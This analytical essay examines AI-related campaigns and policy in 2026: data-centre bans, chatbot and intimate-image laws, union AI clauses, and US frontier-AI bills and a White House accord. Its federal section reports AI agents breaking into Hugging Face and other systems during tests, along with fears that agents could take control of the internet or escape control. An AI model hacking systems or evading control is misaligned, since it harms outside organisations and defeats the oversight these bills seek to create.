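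Governors could act faster. New York, Texas, Pennsylvania and Oregon all introduced some form of pause within two months that summer. New York's applies to sites above 20 megawatts. Texas Governor Greg Abbott had courted the industry a year earlier, but he told the state's environmental regulator to issue no permits for data centres while the grid operator carried out a review. SemiAnalysis's total leaves out the Texas pause. Abbott and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, both bypassed their legislatures, however, so either pause can end as easily as it began. Abbott then lost the governorship to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a pause until legislators pass protections.

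The industry has mostly responded with promises. In the voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, companies agreed that data centres would cover their own costs, but they can't fulfil the whole pledge alone because state regulators decide how a utility divides its costs among customers. A rule from those regulators would protect households better.

Soon after the election an industry group, Infrastructure for America, published a "Good Actor Pledge" with seven commitments, including openness, low water use and paying for power. WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) quotes a representative of another trade group who hopes to "work with them to remove those bans". Ohio's bans could therefore be seriously challenged well before they are two years old. The village of Perry offers a compromise measure that allows data centres but makes developers financially accountable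 for their promises on jobs and tax revenue.

### Whether the projects moved elsewhere

Boulder City, Nevada, is the clearest case of a project moving after a refusal. In May 2026 its planning commission voted 6 to 1 against advancing a data centre proposed for city land. In June the federal government approved the centre on public land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city. *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026) describes the case and argues that projects are heading for places that can't refuse them. West Virginia exempts certified data centres from county and municipal rules altogether, including those on zoning and noise.

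The effect of bans is harder to judge nationally, but they may be reinforcing a move to rural areas that was already happening. *Data center growth is migrating to rural areas in the state* (Texas Public Radio, 2026) cites Pew Research Center findings that 87 per cent of existing data centres are in urban areas but 67 per cent of planned ones are going to rural areas. Most bans are in metropolitan areas (Tilton, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, 2026). However, Pew published its figures in April, before most of the bans existed, and large sites need cheap land and plenty of power whether or not there are bans.

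The two causes are mixed together around San Antonio. The city tightened its rules in October, while construction grew in the surrounding counties, which have almost no zoning powers. County residents have the same grievance as residents of Ohio's towns and could make the same demand, but no local body can grant it.

### Bereaved parents and chatbots

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Other families also sued, including Matthew and Maria Raine, who filed a case against OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025.

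Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by late November. By then, Garcia's case had survived a motion to dismiss, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into chatbots and children, and California had just passed a law. The day before the announcement, two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. It is unclear which of these pressures mattered most, but several grew out of what the parents had told courts and legislators. The company also had relatively little to lose, since it said that fewer than one in ten of its users were minors.

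Unlike the boycotts and marches that other campaigners tried, a lawsuit lets a judge make a company hand over documents and answer for its conduct long after reporters have stopped covering the story. But lawsuits can also end in settlement. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so those cases ended without a verdict that later families could rely on.

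California's chatbot law, SB 243, took about nine months from introduction to signature, much the same as SB 53. Senator Steve Padilla introduced it in January 2025, Garcia campaigned for it, and Newsom signed it on 13 October, less than a year after her lawsuit. It has applied since January 2026 to chatbots that act as companions. Their operators must:

- tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
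- have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break;
- take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images away from those minors.

Anyone injured by a violation of the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Parents therefore don't have to wait for a state official to enforce the law, whereas campaigners do under SB 53.

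On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harming them. He feared that it could amount to a complete ban for minors. Grieving parents supported the bill, but as with the frontier laws, the bill that could have kept a product off the market failed and the one that regulates how a company runs it passed. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* notes that Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, responded by filing a ballot initiative with similar provisions. OpenAI filed a rival measure, and in January 2026 the two sides agreed on a joint one. The threat of a public vote had led OpenAI to bargain, much as it had led California's legislators to bargain over privacy.

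### Intimate images and the Grok scandal

In October 2023 boys at schools in Texas and New Jersey used AI to make fake nude images of girls in their classes. Two of the girls, Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani, became campaigners at 14. Berry's family tried for months to get the images off Snapchat, which removed them after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened.

Cruz, a Republican, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the House ran out of time. Melania Trump campaigned for the bill in the new Congress in 2025. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

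The girls' stories mattered, but so did the lack of opposition from companies. None wanted to defend fake nudes of schoolgirls, and large platforms supported the bill. The main objections came from digital-rights groups, who feared that people would use the 48-hour rule to remove lawful material. Weeks after the signing, Cruz led the attempt to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws. He was evidently willing to help victims with a specific request without supporting AI regulation in general.

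From late December 2025, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, digitally undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some that appeared to show children. The scandal exposed a gap in the American Act, which punishes people who publish such images and makes platforms remove them, but doesn't ban the tools that make them. Regulators opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Within about three weeks of the scandal starting, and after these moves, X said it had stopped the chatbot from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

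European legislators were already negotiating the Digital Omnibus, so they could add a ban to that bill. Britain could act even faster because Parliament had made creating such images a crime in 2025, and ministers only had to bring the offence into force. They did so in February 2026.

| Scandal | Rule | Time to final law | Time until it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| School images, October 2023 | US Take It Down Act | 19 months | 19 months for the crime, 31 for removal by platforms |
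| Grok, from late December 2025 | EU ban on AI-made intimate images and child abuse material | 7 months | 11 months |
| Grok | British offence of creating intimate images | Already passed | Less than 2 months |

The scandals led to rules faster when more of the work had already been done, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. The victims who had campaigned for the British offence before the scandals probably deserve more credit for it than its timing suggests. The EU ban has applied only since 2 December 2026, so it is too early to know how well regulators will enforce it.

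### What the Hollywood strikes won

The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, for 118. Both wanted better pay from streaming, but AI became one of the main disputes. Writers feared that studios would have software draft a script and then pay a person less to fix it, while actors feared that a studio could scan them once and use the digital copy for ever.

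Under the writers' contract, AI can't count as a writer, and its output can't count as source material. This protects pay, because a writer earns less for adapting existing material than for writing an original script. A studio must tell writers if it gives them AI-generated text. It can't force them to use AI, though they may choose to if the studio agrees. The actors' contract requires consent and payment for a digital replica, and a reasonably specific description of how the studio will use it. If a studio scans an actor for a film and then uses the replica in new scenes, it generally owes the actor pay for the days they would have worked.

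A union that thinks a studio has broken these terms can file a grievance and take it to an arbitrator, whose decision a court can enforce. Although no legislature voted for the clauses, this makes them much stronger than Google's principles on weapons. But the union has to find out about the breach, and the contract binds only the companies that signed it. The contract also doesn't settle the major question of whether studios can use writers' scripts to train AI. The writers reserved the right to argue that studios can't, but most of the companies that train the models took no part in the negotiations.

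Both contracts ran their full terms, until May and June 2026, so the clauses meet the two-year standard. Unlike a statute, which stays in force until it is repealed, a clause has to be defended by the union each time the contract expires. American labour law generally requires employers to keep most terms in place after expiry while negotiations continue. Unions can also win similar clauses in other fields. SAG-AFTRA's video-game performers began a strike over AI in July 2024 and a year later ratified a contract with rules on consent and disclosure for digital replicas.

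Publicity helped the strikers, but their leverage came mainly from stopping productions. Few other AI campaigners can put that kind of pressure on the people they are bargaining with. Engineers at AI companies could, as Google's staff showed over Project Maven, but they have no comparable union.

### British musicians and the copyright exception

In December 2024 the British government proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. Musicians, writers and publishers objected that they couldn't realistically track and opt out of every use. In February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest, and national newspapers carried the same campaign slogan on their front pages.

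The campaigners also wanted AI companies to disclose which copyrighted works they used. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, proposed this as an amendment to a data bill. The Lords backed versions of it repeatedly in the spring of 2025, and the Commons, where the government had a large majority, rejected them each time. The bill became law that June without the disclosure requirement, and ministers promised only an economic assessment and a report.

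But the government also retreated, saying in its March 2026 report that it no longer had a preferred option. Only 3 per cent of respondents to its consultation supported the opt-out plan, while 88 per cent wanted to require AI companies to get a licence in every case. Many respondents had their living at stake, so they don't represent the public, but their answers left ministers with few allies outside the technology industry.

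Like the American campaign against preemption, the campaign therefore stopped a change it opposed but failed to win the rule it wanted. Existing copyright law remains, which helps musicians, but it may help less than they hoped because a company can train its model in another country. All three conditions were present: the harm was direct, the amendment was precise, and Parliament could have passed it. But ministers wanted AI investment more. A body that can grant a demand also needs a reason to do so, and a national government has more to weigh than a town council.

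### Whether these wins affect dangerous models

People who fear a catastrophe from AI can object that a company could obey all these rules and still train a model that escapes its control. SB 243 regulates how companion chatbots treat children, regardless of what the underlying model can do. The Hollywood clauses cover scripts and replicas. Data-centre campaigns could in principle slow training by limiting computing power, but the capacity that SemiAnalysis found delayed equals only about 6 per cent of what it expects in 2027.

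Understanding AI raises the worry that local campaigners may also stop campaigning once they have won, and describes how badly the different groups can get on. Some AI safety advocates think the complaints about water are exaggerated, while some opponents of the industry dismiss talk of extinction as hype. One programmer who joined the London march of February 2026 because he feared extinction found most of the speeches "frankly dumb". Angela Huffman, who helped to organise the vote in Upper Sandusky, says she doesn't oppose AI or development in general.

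The best reply is that these campaigns leave behind organised voters, as the Tea Party's rallies did. Conserve Ohio now wants to ban large data centres statewide through a constitutional amendment on the 2027 ballot, which will take far more volunteers than a town petition. Politicians have also begun to connect data centres with wider AI policy. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 to stop data-centre construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. William Lawrence won a seat in Congress from Michigan after campaigning mainly against local data centres, and he also called for a pause in AI development, according to Crowell & Moring.

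It is too early to tell how many voters will follow. Someone who voted against a data centre because of their electricity bill may not care whether Lawrence keeps his promise on AI development. If he drops it and those voters don't notice, the objection will look stronger. It would be a better sign for the campaigners if local groups such as Conserve Ohio added a demand about AI models, because that would show that at least their organisers had linked data centres to AI development.

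## Whether incidents or campaigners moved United States policy in 2026

At the start of 2026 the United States had no federal law on the safety of frontier models, and President Trump was trying to stop states from enforcing theirs. By early December members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the government block a dangerous model, and six companies had promised the White House that they would hire outside safety auditors. Several events could explain the change, and many of them fell within ten weeks of one another:

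| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Two House members release a draft law on frontier AI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 23 July | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act |
| Late July | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies sign "Pacing the Frontier" |
| Week of 7 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning |
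| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slower pace |
| 29 September | Senate talks are at a standstill, and Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| 3 December | The White House and the companies set deadlines for the accord |

### Two bills within two days

In July AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order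 a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure is very little time to write a bill, and the terms suggest that Lieu and Moran had most of the text ready. An incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents began their break-in during a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. Anyone drafting a bill in response would probably have made sure it covered that break-in. The disclosure may well have determined the bill's timing, but it doesn't seem to have shaped its contents.

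The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, has a clearer history. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had released a 269-page draft for comment on 4 June. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that analysts at the law firm DLA Piper thought the draft's frontier provisions drew on laws in California, New York and Illinois. The July text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53. Campaigners for that law had therefore helped shape a federal bill before the public knew about the break-ins.

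Some of the credit belongs to people who advised lawmakers. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Peters said advice from researchers, experts and civil-society advocates had improved the June draft.

### Employees ask for a way to slow down

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted the US government to back work between countries on ways, both technical and political, to control the speed of automated AI development. They included chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists. The number of signatures later passed 1,300, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides, a California Democrat.

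The letter came out within ten days of OpenAI's disclosure. Getting that many employees of rival companies to agree on a text usually takes longer, so the organisers had probably started before the news broke. The disclosure may still have persuaded some people to sign.

Whitesides' office describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the letter. The bill would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. Few bills are so explicitly linked to a public appeal. But monitoring is a much smaller step than slowing down, and leaders of the companies had effectively endorsed it by signing the letter.

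### Congress does little in August

The incidents do not seem to have been enough to move Congress, which showed little sign of acting in the following weeks. On 4 September, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that no committee seemed to be preparing a hearing. Twenty representatives had signed a letter asking the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, for open hearings, but a congressional staff member told Irwin that such requests had gone nowhere during the August recess. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced a bill to ban superintelligence, but Irwin thought it had no chance of passing.

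The calendar explains part of this. The Senate was away until 14 September, and House leaders had cut two weeks from the session so that members could campaign. Congress also had a budget bill and a war with Iran to deal with. But members can schedule hearings during a recess, and they probably would have if a disaster had frightened their voters.

Birkland's conditions for an effective focusing event help explain the weak response. Organised groups were ready, but the harm was hard for outsiders to see. Nobody had died, and most people had never heard of Hugging Face. Irwin thought the rest of the country was paying more attention to data centres and roadside surveillance cameras than to the break-in.

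### Coxon's post reaches a larger audience

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in the week of 7 September and wrote that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. More senior researchers had given similar warnings before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares how many views their posts received:

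| Who resigned | When | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million within days |

Coxon's post got at least 16 times as many views as Leike's and roughly 100 times as many as Sharma's. The counts cover different lengths of time and can include repeat views by the same user, but these problems are too small to explain the whole gap. The messenger's rank and the basic message don't explain it either, so the audience had probably changed.

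The incidents are an obvious reason, because a claim that AI companies might lose control of their systems was easier to believe once some of them had lost control of agents in a test. But Lichtenberg thinks data centres mattered more. Three polling and research organisations found that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma's warning was fading. By September, 64 per cent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building them quickly was a good thing. People who already distrusted the industry may have been more willing to share an insider's accusation against it.

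Comparing Sharma's resignation with Coxon's can't separate these explanations, because both the change in opinion and the break-ins came between the two. If a similar resignation in May or June had also reached tens of millions of people, the incidents would look much less important.

Coxon's post also had the advantage of support from Anthropic researchers. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team there, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Two others backed Coxon's account. Lichtenberg also discusses "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. In a cascade, a little early help from a few popular accounts can produce an enormous audience, so a hundredfold difference in views doesn't mean that public concern grew a hundredfold.

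Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the attempt to stop states from enforcing AI laws, responded within about 48 hours, calling the risk "scary as hell". The Senate was still in recess, so its return to work can't explain the remark. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported several new bipartisan efforts in the week after AI company employees went public. Less than two weeks earlier, Irwin had found Congress quiet.

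Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced one of the proposals, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in autumn 2025. The bill would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September 2026 the two senators wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote, and said the break-ins had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do. The incidents gave them a new argument, and the week's attention gave them a good time to make it, but neither had led them to write the bill.

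### Amodei's essay and the Senate talks

Dario Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace of development and seeking cooperation between countries. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Amodei feared a group of AI agents could take control of "the entire internet" within six to twelve months. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

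The essay can't have started the activity in Congress, because Cruz had already spoken and people with knowledge of the negotiations had talked to Semafor on 10 September. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026), which cites those people, links lawmakers' proposals to the cyber incidents and to the fear that developers were losing control of their models. The essay could still have helped by weakening the objection that safety rules would ruin the industry.

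It didn't have that effect on Trump at first. On 14 September he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Speaker Johnson had said the day before that Congress should not "smother American innovation".

Senators were meanwhile drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal duty to take reasonable precautions), let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On 16 September campaigners sent Senate leaders a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Consumer Reports. They cited the break-ins and the whistleblowers, and asked for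 mandatory government standards, compulsory independent audits and federal minimum rules that states could exceed, instead of a law that overrides state rules.

By then Congress had little time left to act. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Senator John Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring a kill switch that companies would control. Any one senator could block it by objecting. Kennedy thought a broader AI bill was impossible before the election and probably after it too.

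Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a broader bill anyway. On 29 September they said there would be no committee action before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said they didn't yet have a bipartisan agreement. Coxon's warning was only about three weeks old, so publicity had hardly had time to fade. The talks ran into the usual difficulties of writing a law, which the approaching election made worse.

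### The accord and its auditors

Later that day Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Senate talks had already stalled, so the accord didn't cause the stall, but it may make a future bill seem less urgent.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Under it, each company should monitor its models, set up a team to check that its internal controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check them again, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or specify how to test a model.

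The incidents clearly influenced the text's provision that companies ensure their models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. The use of outside evaluators resembles Amodei's proposal, but campaigners had wanted independent audits since the 2023 pause letter, and SB 1047 would have required them. The resemblance therefore doesn't prove that Amodei was responsible. The voluntary form is a better clue to the companies' influence, because it gave the public a visible response while leaving the companies in charge of the details.

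Trump then set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It started work in October with a 120-day timetable and told companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December it met the signatories to agree on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives as follows:

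- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and "will aim to" have its independent board committee review compliance.

These deadlines have no legal force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls the accord nonbinding, so a company without an auditor on 1 January will not have broken any law by missing the date. If it falsely told customers it had one, the Federal Trade Commission could sue it for deception, but that would punish the false claim without getting an auditor appointed.

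The companies still have reasons to comply. CNA reports that in June the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, so companies may think it unwise to embarrass the White House. Hiring an auditor is also cheap and easy to verify. Checking whether the auditor saw anything important will be much harder, because the companies choose and pay their auditors and the accord sets no minimum level of access.

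### What voters were saying in November

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cites, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll with a similar result and think voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to act on AI.

That claim is stronger than the evidence. A voter can call five issues major factors, so the figure doesn't measure how much weight AI had against the others. When asked without prompting, voters had named inflation, immigration and health care far more often than AI, as the CeSIA post noted. The question also combined AI with data centres, so voters who worried about electricity bills, worried about extinction or wanted fewer rules could all give the same answer.

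Many voters were probably judging Trump. The president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterm elections since the Second World War, so Democrats could have expected gains even if AI had not been an issue. Trump had opposed AI regulation, so a vote against him over prices helped to elect a Congress friendlier to AI rules. A better test would compare districts that had prominent AI or data-centre disputes with politically similar districts that didn't. If Democrats gained more in the first group, the issue probably won them votes.

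The industry-backed group Leading the Future had taken part in nearly 30 races by late June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Axios concluded that such groups had made AI a more visible issue for voters, an effect they surely didn't intend.

The main rival was Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million, but *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* says the gift could legally fund only education and public awareness, not election spending. Political committees linked to the group had spent $3.48 million when that account was written.

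The primary results were mixed, with Alex Bores losing in New York and Doug Fiefia winning in Utah. The number of winners a committee backed is a poor measure of its influence, because committees often support candidates who would have won anyway. Politicians may also respond to the threat of spending even when committees spend nothing in their races.

### Stronger bills by December

In July, the L.A. Times called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal regulation of AI yet (*This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, 2026). By 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford were describing two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, that way (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

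| | FRONTIER, July | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI, draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Trahan | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who checks models | Independent auditors | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main duty | Publish safety information, report incidents and undergo audits | The same, with more reporting and audits of AI that helps to build AI | Get government approval before release | Meet government safety standards |
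| State laws | No new state duties in three areas | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |

The July bill already contained an emergency power. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this power a "big stick" attached to a bill mainly about transparency. All three December proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

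The SAFE AI draft fits the July break-ins much better than the Kill Switch Act does. It would require companies to test models before internal use as well as before release, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. Those clauses would matter in a case like Hugging Face's. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, which Hashim and colleagues say no earlier bill had directly attempted. Amodei and the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" had asked for something close to that.

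Campaigners can claim some influence on the December bills, which would leave state laws in place. Some of the bills also include government standards and compulsory checks. Campaigners had requested all three in September. Company leaders have a weaker claim. In October Anthropic was privately offering lawmakers its own draft, which would override some state laws, including California's. Under that draft, the Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order to halt a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

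As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a binding federal law on frontier models. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, and the Kill Switch Act was in committee.

### Sixty votes, a veto and rival committees

Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 must start again in the new Congress. Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected to their fourth-highest post, wants the Kill Switch Act passed before then. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, shows how slowly bills can move. Obernolte and Trahan split their June draft into separate bills because it might otherwise have gone to eight House committees. Eleven of those bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

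The new Democratic majorities will help, but most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate. Democrats have 56 seats, so they need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If every member votes, Democrats would need all their own members plus 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. The Senate can reach large majorities on related subjects. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections for electricity customers near data centres, though much of the bill concerns federal permits.

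Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a temporary select committee on AI because he fears the public thinks Congress has done nothing. Cruz told reporters that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Some incoming Democratic committee leaders in the House want to protect their own authority and have lobbied against a similar panel. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, hasn't said which arrangement he prefers.

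Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, opponents would have time to seek a delay before most of its measures took effect, as they did with the EU's AI Act. Those measures would start 18 months after enactment, although the power to issue emergency orders would come almost immediately. If Trump signed the bill in June 2027, most duties would begin in December 2028, a month after the next presidential election.

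### Who deserves the credit

The incidents are the most likely reason the subject became urgent. Hawley and Blumenthal cited them, and the accord's text reflects them. But they can't explain everything, because the FRONTIER Act's draft and the forced suspension of Anthropic's models came before the July disclosures. Congress also did very little for six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

Earlier campaigns and inside work supplied much of what lawmakers proposed, including the definition of catastrophe that Obernolte and Trahan used. This fits Kingdon's view that a proposal usually has to exist before a policy window opens. It is harder to show that public campaigning about extinction had prepared voters. If Lichtenberg is right, the campaigns against data centres did more to prepare Coxon's audience, even though many of the people involved weren't worried about extinction.

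Company leaders probably mattered most to the accord, since a voluntary agreement needs their consent. There is little evidence that Amodei's essay was decisive in Congress. The essay came after the first political reactions to Coxon, and it didn't rescue the Senate talks. Coxon is hard to classify because his post was certainly publicity but doesn't seem to have been part of an organised campaign.

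If both a shock and a ready proposal were necessary, asking what share of the credit each deserves makes little sense. It would still be useful to know whether either could have worked alone. Several kinds of evidence would help:

- Drafting records would show whether Lieu and Moran had finished their bill before 21 July, and who proposed the accord's auditor clause and when.
- A poll that repeated one question every week from June to September would show whether concern rose after the break-ins, after Coxon's post or after Amodei's essay.
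- Every member of Congress heard about the same incidents, but campaigners had briefed only some of them beforehand. If those members backed new rules more often than colleagues with similar districts and views, the briefings probably helped. Campaigners tend to approach sympathetic members first, so the comparison would need to use positions taken before any briefing.
- Members who had opposed AI rules on the industry's behalf could show whether the leaders mattered. If they changed sides soon after 12 September and gave Amodei's support as their reason, his essay would deserve more credit than it gets here.
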